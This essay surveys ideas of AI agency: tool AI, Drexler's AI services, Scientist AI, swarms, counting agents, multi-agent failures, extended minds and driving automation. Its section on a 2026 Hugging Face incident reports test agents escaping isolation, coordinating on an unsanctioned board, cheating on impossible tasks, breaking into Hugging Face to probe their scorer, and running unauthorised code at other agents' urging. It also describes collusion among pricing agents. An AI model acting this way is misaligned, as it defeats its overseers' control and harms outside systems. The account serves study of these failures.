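Choosing each test after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a drug starts to work at one of 1,024 possible doses, and each test shows whether a given dose is high enough. A system that chooses tests this way can halve the range each time and find the lowest dose that works in 10 tests. If it had to choose every test in advance, it would need 1,023 to guarantee the same result.

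However, the system can gain this advantage without permission to act alone. It could recommend each test and wait for a scientist to approve it. If a test takes a week and an approval takes an hour, the approvals add less than 1% to the total time. Approvals slow the work much more when the actions are quick. A thousand software tests of one second each take about 17 minutes, but approving each one for a minute would add nearly 17 hours.

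Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for fast, cheap and reversible actions, because people gain little by checking each one. It is weaker for slow or expensive actions. Legal rules also affect competition. If the law requires an official to make the final decision on a benefits claim, a ministry cannot gain an advantage by leaving the official out. The official may still start to approve the system's recommendations without reading them.

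### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute questions the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be a single mind with goals. He describes AI development as the production of services that perform tasks, such as translating text or developing new AI services. As AI takes over more of the development work, the services could improve faster and faster and eventually cover almost everything people want done. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services.

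In this picture, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services and the process that develops them. No single system has to rewrite itself or have goals of its own. To design a bridge, for example, people could use one service to propose shapes, another to calculate loads and a third to estimate costs, and then choose a design themselves. Agents still exist, but only as one class of product.

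Drexler also has a partial answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulative advice. He distinguishes between optimising advice for its results and predicting what an action would lead to if the client took it. Suppose an adviser system scores a message by how much money the client ends up with. Exaggerating the benefits of the best investment can raise the score, because the client might otherwise choose a worse one. A system that instead estimates what each investment would earn if chosen doesn't improve its score by persuading the client. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. Clients may, for example, prefer an adviser that flatters them.

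He responds to the economic argument by saying that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company may lose money if a person has to approve each trade, but not if its directors take a day to decide whether to enter a new market. People can also guide and monitor AI research without taking part in every step, so oversight need not slow it down much.

This is persuasive for single large decisions, but many small decisions can also add up to a strategy. If a shop lets software set its prices, choose its suppliers and decide which customers get credit, the software may determine what kind of business the shop becomes without anyone delegating that decision. Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents or empower bad actors, and that researchers still need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of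 services.

Similarly, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues see no reason why providers, optimisers or extenders could not also become more general by covering more and more tasks, though researchers often picture a general AI as an agent.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose "Scientist AI", a system that would be non-agentic by design. It would try to explain the world from observations, whereas current language models learn to imitate people and to please them. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

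The system is supposed to keep track of its uncertainty by considering many theories instead of relying on the most likely one. In a simplified form, the calculation is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose someone asks whether releasing a new microbe into a river would cause serious harm, and only two theories fit the data. The first theory has a probability of 70%, and under it the chance of harm is 1%. The second has a probability of 30%, and under it the chance of harm is 50%. The answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157, or about 16%. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%.

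Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could use the Scientist AI to speed up research, and that it could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and separate software would block the action if that probability was too high.

One objection to the Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, then carry out that action. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would choose actions and observe their effects. Safety would then depend on who had access to the Scientist AI, which the model's design cannot control.

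Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail raises the same question about boundaries, because it has no goal of its own but forms part of a larger system that does. A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. If the definition leaves out damage to a company's reputation, the guardrail will not block an action that causes only that damage.

There is also the technical problem that no computer can consider every theory about the world, so the system has to choose which ones to examine and when to stop. Gwern would count these choices as actions, and training a system to make them well might bring back some of the goal-directedness that its designers wanted to avoid. The designers might prevent this by rewarding only accurate probabilities, but they would have to test whether the system had learned only to produce those.

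### What people had built by 2026

The development of language models supports parts of both sides' arguments. Training a model to predict the next word gave it a wide range of abilities, from translation to programming, before anyone connected it to tools. Many people had expected such general ability to require an agent, so this result supports Karnofsky and Drexler, who thought a system could be very capable without pursuing goals in the world.

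But developers are adding the ability to act to some products that people already use, as Gwern predicted. ChatGPT started as a chat-only product. It had too little agency for the first AI Agent Index, but it had gained more tools by the end of 2025 and is listed in the second. Bürokratt is following a similar path in government.

Users have also given up some control. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users let it work without manual approval more often than new users did, although they also interrupted it more. A system that shows each action and waits for approval is close to what Karnofsky calls a tool, which means many people could have used Claude Code as a tool but chose to use it as an agent.

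There is also some evidence for Gwern's claim about learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a language model by rewarding correct answers and letting the model find its own way of reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Learning to choose its own steps made the model better at the task, but those steps were text, and it didn't need to act on anything outside the conversation. The result therefore supports Gwern's claim that choosing calculations helps a system to think, but it doesn't show that the system also needs access to things like a bank account or a laboratory.

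Drexler's picture only partly fits the market. Companies sell AI for particular tasks, and people combine these products, but many of them run on the same few general-purpose models, so the services are less separate than they look. A fault in one model could affect a translation service, a tutor and a coding agent at the same time.

Scientist AI is harder to judge because the 2025 paper presented a research plan, not a finished system. A fair test would compare it with an agent that had similar computing power, on tasks such as proposing experiments or predicting their results. If Scientist AI did about as well as the agent, Gwern's argument about learning would be much weaker, although his economic argument would remain.

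Narrower systems that are not agents have already proved extremely valuable. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is an estimator that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists decide which proteins to look up and what to do with the predictions. They lose little time by making those decisions themselves, because the laboratory work that follows can take months.

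## When do many units form a swarm, one agent or many agents?

Some AI systems consist of many units that act at the same time, such as a fleet of fifty drones or a thousand copies of one language model run by a company. People can describe such a system as a swarm, one agent or many agents. Their choice affects what they inspect after a failure and whom they hold responsible.

### What roboticists mean by a swarm

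Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on "cellular robotic systems". They described a grid of many simple robots that could form patterns together, although each robot interacted only with its neighbours.

In *Swarm Robotics* (2005), the roboticist Erol Şahin set out criteria for when a group of robots counts as a swarm:

- the robots are physical machines that sense and act by themselves, without a central controller;
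- the method of coordination works for large numbers of them;
- the group contains only a few kinds of robot, with many of each kind;
- each robot is relatively incapable of doing the task alone, or inefficient at it;
- each robot senses and communicates only locally.

Şahin meant these criteria to show how swarm-like a group is, not as a strict checklist. A robot football team meets them poorly, because it has few players and someone gives them different roles before the match. The criteria also explain why engineers want swarms. A group of interchangeable robots with no leader can lose several and keep working, and if the robots communicate only locally, engineers can add more without overloading a central computer.

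### A flock that no drone plans

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, simulated flocks of birds with three rules: avoid collisions, match the speed and direction of nearby birds, and stay close to them. A simplified version of the second rule is enough to show how a group can do something that none of its members represents.

Suppose four drones, A, B, C and D, fly in a ring, and each can detect only the drones on either side of it. Every second, each drone changes its heading to the average of its own and its two neighbours' headings. The table gives the headings in degrees clockwise from north.

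| Second | A | B | C | D | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 | 81 | 108 | 108 |
| 1 | 45 | 36 | 72 | 63 | 36 |
| 2 | 48 | 51 | 57 | 60 | 12 |
| 3 | 53 | 52 | 56 | 55 | 4 |

After one second, for example, A's heading is (0 + 27 + 108) / 3 = 45°. The gap shrinks to a third of its size each second, and the drones settle on 54°, the average of the four original headings. No drone started at 54° or calculated the average of all four. No drone's program contains an instruction to agree on a direction, so an engineer who read it would not find the group's course there.

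A ground station could produce the same formation by sending every drone the heading 54°. The two fleets would look alike, but only the first fleet could still agree on a new heading if the station lost power. Drone light shows usually work more like the second fleet. Each drone follows a path that a designer calculated in advance, so the show looks like a swarm but doesn't meet Şahin's criteria.

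### Orchestrated teams of language models

The 2020 definition by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, independent units that cooperate or compete, is broader than Şahin's because the units don't have to be simple, physical or limited to local communication.

One of their examples, a robotic warehouse, shows how far apart the two definitions are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes automated warehouses as highly controlled settings. If one program plans every robot's route, the warehouse isn't a swarm by Şahin's criteria, and it is doubtful whether its robots are independent units at all.

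AI companies also use "swarm" for groups of language-model agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the developer of Kimi K2.5 as saying that the model can "self-direct an agent swarm with up to 100 sub-agents". Here one model directs the sub-agents, whereas Şahin's swarms have no leader.

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe teams in which an orchestrator directs specialised sub-agents, as in Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern. For example, a planning agent might break up a task and save intermediate results in a shared memory, while another agent fetches data from an outside service. Zhu and colleagues define "agentic systems" as teams of this kind, much as the OECD interprets "agentic AI", although their introduction also allows an agentic system to consist of a single agent.

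In an orchestrated team, every sub-agent may work on the wrong thing if the orchestrator misunderstands the task. A leaderless flock has no component whose failure would stop the whole group, but it also has no single place where an operator can correct it.

### Central control and independence

Two questions help to separate these systems: does one part decide what the others do, and do the units have different goals and principals?

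| | The units share a principal and a task | The units have different principals and goals |
|---|---|---|
| **One part directs the others** | An orchestrated team of coding agents | Self-driving cars with different owners, which one controller directs through a junction |
| **No part directs the others** | A drone fleet that follows local rules | Unrelated buying and selling agents that meet in a market |

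"Independent" could refer to the units' control or to their interests. The drones are independent only in their control, while the market agents are independent in both. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list a drone swarm as an example, so they presumably mean independence of control. The market then fits their definition too, because it coordinates its units through competition. It does not fit Şahin's definition, because trading agents are not robots and need not be simple.

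A system's position on the grid can also change. If the coding agents start choosing their own tasks from a shared list, the orchestrator has less control and the team becomes more like the drone fleet. If a ground station starts planning every drone's route, the fleet becomes more like the orchestrated team.

### Is a thousand copies one agent or a thousand?

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem of counting agents with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something in this group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

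The answer depends heavily on what people count. Suppose a software company runs 1,000 copies of one model for 40 shops. Each shop has 25 copies, of which 20 buy stock and five check the purchases for fraud.

| What to count | Number of agents | When this count helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights (the model's trained parameters) | 1 | Correcting a fault in the model |
| Running instances | 1,000 | Finding out which copy did something |
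| Goals | 80, if each shop's buyers share one goal and its fraud checkers share another | Predicting which copies will cooperate |
| Principals | 40, or 41 with the software company | Deciding who is responsible |

Copies with the same weights tend to share weaknesses. If a forged invoice fools one buyer, it may well fool the other buyers and the fraud checkers too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 different models. But counting agents by their weights would treat a buyer and the checker that examines its purchases as one agent, even though they have different instructions and memories.

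Counting each instance as an agent makes the buyer and the checker two agents, but it can be hard to say where one instance ends. Arbel and colleagues point out that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. A scaffold can also stop one instance and pass its notes to another, which continues the work. An investigator tracking the running program would count two agents in that case, but might count only one if they tracked the memory instead.

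Counting by principal corresponds to what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which connects each action to a person. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Counting by goal is closer to their "thick" identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because a person may not know what an agent is doing and so cannot always prevent harm. A penalty aimed at the agent could deter it, but only if the penalty interfered with that agent's goals and not another's.

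Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, and its official actions would carry a digital certificate that traces back to its owners. They expect the AI systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, because otherwise those systems could lose resources they need. A-corps that made poor choices would tend to run out of money, and the survivors would each behave like one agent.

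The certificate would help with contracts and payments, but an AI system doesn't need a certificate to break into a network. Investigators might still trace the break-in to the A-corp that owned the computing power. The proposal also assumes that AI systems pursue lasting goals and are careful about whom they trust.

A thousand copies of one model are one model and a thousand instances, so the number of "agents" depends on the question being asked. Anyone who reports that a system has "1,000 agents" should say what they counted.

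### When does a group have aims of its own?

A group could itself be an agent, in addition to its members. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply this idea to organisations such as companies and courts. They count a group as an agent if it represents how things are, has aims, and acts on its representations to pursue those aims. It also has to keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which is difficult even if each member's own judgements are consistent.

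Suppose three AI agents vote on an expense claim. The company pays a claim only if the receipt is genuine and the amount is within its policy.

| | Is the receipt genuine? | Is it within policy? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers follow the company's rule, but the majority's answers break it. The group could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and applying the rule to the results. It would then pay the claim, although two of its three members would have refused. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on those of its members but need not match the majority view on each question.

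By this account, the four drones are not a group agent. They settle on a heading, but nothing in the fleet represents the group's aim or checks whether the group's judgements are consistent. A market isn't a group agent either, because its prices reflect what many traders know and want without giving the market an aim. The orchestrated team comes closer, since it has a shared plan and a way to settle disagreements. But if the orchestrator settles all of them, it is simpler to call the team one agent with helpers. The best candidate for a group agent is a team whose members follow a common procedure that no single member controls.

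As with a single system, whether a swarm counts as one agent or many depends partly on where the observer draws the boundary. Hammond and colleagues consider a more practical version of the question. In what they call "emergent agency", a combination of harmless systems may develop goals or abilities that none of them has alone.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in groups of agents into three types, depending on the agents' goals and on whether people want them to cooperate.

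**Miscoordination** occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Suppose one coding agent renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name. Each change works on its own, but the combined program doesn't run.

**Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, buying agents for 40 shops might each send thousands of requests to a supplier's website to get the last heaters before winter, crashing the website so that none of them can buy anything. Each agent may be doing what its shop wants, so making the agents more obedient would not solve the problem.

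**Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing sellers keep prices high. Sellers can do this without exchanging messages. Suppose two shops each earn €100 a day if both charge a high price for a lamp, and €60 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns €140 and the other earns €20. A pricing agent that cuts its price earns €40 more on the first day, but if its rival then matches the cut permanently, it earns €40 less on every later day. Two agents that learn this from experience may both keep the price high.

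Something similar may already have happened at German petrol stations. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied places with two competing stations and found that profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The evidence is indirect because they had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices changed.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weak security. The same factor can lead to different failures. For example, agents that lack information about one another may duplicate work if they share a goal, or fail to reach a bargain if their goals differ.

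### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so most did not use the board.

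Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this set. The agents soon worked out how to get the required answers by cheating, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

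Some agents began to assign work to others, though nobody had appointed a leader. METR estimates that one of them sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources, including the commands HOLD and VETO. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The rules worked less well when one agent announced a risky step but gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

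The incident meets the 2020 definition of a swarm, but only some of Şahin's criteria.

| Definition or criterion | Did the group meet it? |
|---|---|
| Coordination of independent units (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Yes. The agents had separate runs and tasks, and mostly cooperated. |
| Physical robots (Şahin) | No. They were software. |
| Many units of a few kinds (Şahin) | Yes. About 95% ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. |
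| Units that are relatively incapable alone (Şahin) | Partly. They were highly capable, but many could not complete their tasks alone. |
| Local sensing and communication (Şahin) | No. Agents could read messages from across the group on the shared board. |
| No central controller (Şahin) | Mostly. Several agents coordinated others, but none controlled the whole group. |

The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". This is weak evidence about what they were, since language models learn such words from human writing.

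People responding to the incident needed more than one way of counting agents. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model, which treats all its copies as one source of risk. METR wanted to know which agent had done what, so it had to distinguish instances. It was unsure at first whether each name on the board referred to one consistent agent, but more complete records later let it trace almost any message to its sender. The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message, and after one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 started using digital signatures.

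Memory sometimes passed from one instance to another. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more computing budget left, and the newcomer took over much of the first agent's work. Counting by principal instead gives only one agent, since OpenAI was the only principal, although it had not authorised the attack.

It is harder to tell whether the group had an aim of its own. METR had AI tools classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 were interested in the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. The common aim may therefore have been mostly an individual aim that many agents had.

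A better sign of a group aim is that some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others information. Many of these agents had already concluded that they would fail, so they had little to lose. Still, one had a very large budget left when others persuaded it to end its run early. In List and Pettit's terms, the board had shared records and some ways of making joint decisions, but no reliable way to keep its judgements consistent. OpenAI similarly wrote that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

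METR's evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than its evidence that they communicated and divided up the work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where there were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR warns that the summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

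All three of Hammond and colleagues' failure types help describe the incident. For OpenAI, the main problem was unwanted cooperation, which resembles collusion even though the agents were not competitors in a market. There was also miscoordination, as when one agent's frequent updates blocked other agents' work on the same attack. And there was conflict, because some agents refused to join and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

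The incident also weakens the case for A-corps, which depends on AI systems being careful about whom they trust. OpenAI found that its agents often adopted goals from other agents without enough scrutiny. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Arbel and colleagues could reply that A-corps run by such careless systems would eventually fail, but those A-corps could do a lot of damage first.

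OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training models to work together on shared tasks. It is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. They will need to distinguish an orchestrator that has authority over them from an agent that gives orders without authority, because an agent that distrusted every message would be of little use in a team.

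## When is an AI system part of its user?

An extender is coupled so closely to a person that it adds to the person's own abilities, which makes it hard to say where the user ends and the tool begins. Philosophers argued about this long before anyone applied the question to AI, mostly with examples such as notebooks and pencils.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about one second. Players therefore often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits.

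Suppose a future player has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly count as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only relevant difference they see is that it is outside the skull. Their parity argument is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens elsewhere.

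Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and they say that Otto also believed this before he opened the notebook.

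Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook would add a step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does, whereas nobody explains Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. It also matters little that a thief could take the notebook or that Otto can't read it in the shower, because Inga loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk.

Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything a person consults is part of the mind. They list four features of Otto's case:

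- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically accepts what he reads there;
- he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary. It would exclude much of what a chatbot provides, since a language model can write a sentence that its user has never considered. The third feature gives a user who checks every answer a weaker claim to an extended mind than a user who believes everything, even though checking is sensible when a model sometimes invents facts.

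### The pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of this view. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), they joke that by Clark's reasoning a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the mistake of concluding that one thing is part of another because the two closely affect each other the "coupling-constitution fallacy". A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but is not part of the muscle.

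Aizawa (2010), in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, repeats their earlier example of a thermostat. A metal strip inside the thermostat expands as the room warms and so controls the heater. The expansion affects the whole heating system but takes place only in the strip. In the same way, a notebook can guide Otto's thinking while the thinking takes place only in his brain.

Adams and Aizawa therefore want an account of what makes a process cognitive. They suggest that it must involve content that doesn't depend on a convention. The word "dog" on paper means dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas a state of Otto's brain has its meaning without anyone having to agree on it. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) claim only that nobody has shown a case in which a mind extends beyond the body, not that one never could.

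Clark replied that it hardly makes sense to ask whether a pencil is cognitive by itself, since a single neuron isn't cognitive by itself either, yet it belongs to a system that thinks. Aizawa answered that some parts can sensibly be called cognitive, such as the left half of the brain, and that the 2001 paper was about processes rather than objects. Clark also pointed out that people can reason with imagined diagrams of overlapping circles, whose meaning is set by convention. Adams and Aizawa accepted that convention gives circles on paper their meaning, but said that it doesn't explain how the mental image gets its meaning.

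In *Cognitive Spread*, another reply, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They agree that the critics have found an important question about when cognition spreads across a coupled system. They answer that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its activity means. Otto plausibly does this with his notebook, for example by correcting an entry that turns out to be wrong.

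Some of the evidence against extended minds is out of date. In 2010 Adams and Aizawa argued that brains and devices process information differently. As evidence, they listed things that brains could do and consumer electronics could not, such as processing language, recognising faces in varied conditions, and driving cars. Computers can now do all three. This removes that evidence but doesn't refute their view, because a machine can do the same task as a brain by a different process.

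The parity argument is also hard to apply to AI. A system that finds patterns in a million medical scans does something no human brain could do, so it isn't much help to ask whether its work would count as thinking if it happened in the head. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo prefer a later argument, in which the tool and the brain make different contributions that fit together. They treat coupling as a matter of degree, which depends on things like how much a person trusts a tool and how hard it would be for someone else to use it.

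### Four ways to use a translation system

Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), turned the philosophical idea into a category of AI system. They define a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual outside a person that is coupled to them and makes their thinking possible or better. If it is taken away, "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost". An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. The definition can also apply to extenders of animals or other AI systems.

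An extender differs from a lesson because its benefit is lost when it is removed, whereas someone who has learned a rule of thumb keeps the benefit after the teacher leaves. The phrase "more than" covers atrophy, when a person who stops using the extender does worse than before they had it.

They write *A* for the person and *E* for the AI system, and use four notations for how the two can be related. They use translation to show the differences, but mention collaboration only as a contrast, so the collaboration example in this table was added for illustration.

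| Relation | Notation | How the translation gets done |
|---|---|---|
| The system replaces the person | *A* ← *E* | The person submits a whole text and receives a finished translation |
| The person internalises what the system does | *AE* | The person studies the system's translations, learns elegant solutions from them, and later translates without it |
| The system extends the person | *A*[*E*] | The person regularly works through texts with an interactive system, choosing what to give it, spotting where it fails and correcting it |
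| The person and the system collaborate | *A* + *E* | An autonomous system takes half the chapters, makes its own decisions about style, and agrees on shared terms with the person |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the extended translator to do much better than either the person or the system alone, provided the person knows a little of both languages, but they don't test this. They explain that the person keeps control and reorganises the whole task around what the system does well, instead of handing over part of it.

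The square brackets mean the result is still one individual with greater abilities, while the plus sign means a group of two. This affects who owns the work. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that whatever an extended person creates should belong to that person, while collaborators would share it.

The removal condition mainly distinguishes extension from learning and can't separate all four relations by itself. If the service that translates whole texts shuts down, its customers also lose all its benefit, yet Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that such a service is not an extender. The definition excludes it because it lacks close coupling. Drugs that improve concentration also stop working when people stop taking them, but the definition excludes them because they act inside the brain.

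### Testing what people lose

The condition can be expressed as a simple calculation using measurements of how well a person does before using the system, while using it, and after it is taken away.

share of benefit lost = (score with system − score after removal) / (score with system − score before)

Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 alone and 80 with the system. If the score falls back to 60 when the system is taken away, the share of the benefit lost is 20/20 = 1. If it falls to 55, the share is 25/20 = 1.25, which indicates that the translator's own skill has atrophied. If it falls only to 70, the share is 10/20 = 0.5, because the translator has learned something. In that last case, it seems better to call the system partly an extender and partly a teacher, although it wouldn't count as an extender under a literal reading of the definition.

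Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that AI could cause atrophy because people tend to avoid mental effort, but they present no measurements of it. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

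The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its size is uncertain.

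This looks like atrophy, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations (including those with AI) compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more.

The rate with AI is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before the AI arrived. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the doctors did worse with AI than they had before it, so there would be no benefit to lose and the formula would not apply. But trials have generally found that such systems help doctors detect more adenomas, so something besides lost skill may have lowered both of the later rates. Alternatively, the doctors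 may have searched less carefully in general once they were used to the AI.

All the doctors in the study were experienced, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A study that followed them for several months after the AI was removed could help distinguish these explanations, since a habit of attention might return faster than a lost skill.

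Randomised experiments give clearer results, but they are about learning a skill rather than losing one. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got 48% higher practice grades than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A second chatbot, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, raised practice grades by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

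When the AI was taken away, the students whose chatbot gave hints lost all of their advantage, and the students with the ordinary chatbot ended up at a disadvantage. Both chatbots used the same kind of model, so whether an extender weakens its user depends partly on how its designers make it respond.

Professionals can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. They weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show what happens to developers who use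 AI for years, or to skills they already had.

Whether this matters depends on how likely the person is to be without the system. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who navigates the city very well with an app but hardly at all without it. If the app fails, she may just be late, but a doctor whose AI fails could miss a cancer. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore recommend that certification cover both how people perform with an extender and what happens when it changes or stops working.

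### Cars that drivers mistake for agents

People can also misjudge how much an extender does. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested in 2020 that some accidents with "self-driving" cars happened because people regarded the cars as agents when they were only extenders. They added that terms such as "auto-pilot" made the confusion worse. "Agent" here means a car meant to drive by itself. In the broadest sense of the word, even cruise control is an agent, because it senses its surroundings and acts.

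SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The last column of the table shows how the distinction between extenders and agents applies to these levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives | At most an extender |
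| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving | Extender |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road and corrects the car at any time | Extender |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the car requests it | Agent until it hands back control |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Need not be ready to drive in those conditions | Agent |
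| 5 | Drives itself anywhere that a person could | Need not drive at all | Agent |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse from the driver's seat because at both levels the car may steer and brake for many minutes without help. They differ in who is responsible for noticing a problem.

In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, a level 2 system, left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 70 miles per hour. The driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2020) concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of its limitations. The driver did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The Board also blamed the car's ineffective monitoring of his attention.

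He treated an extender as though it were an agent, but he may have understood what it was. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. A person can know that a system needs watching and still stop watching, because hours of uneventful driving make it hard to concentrate. A clearer name might help drivers who don't know what their car can do, but drivers who do know would probably benefit more if the car checked that they were looking at the road.

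Level 3 adds the problem of lost skill. A driver who lets the car do most of the driving gets less practice, but may have to take over in conditions that are difficult for the car.

### Can an assistant that works alone be an extender?

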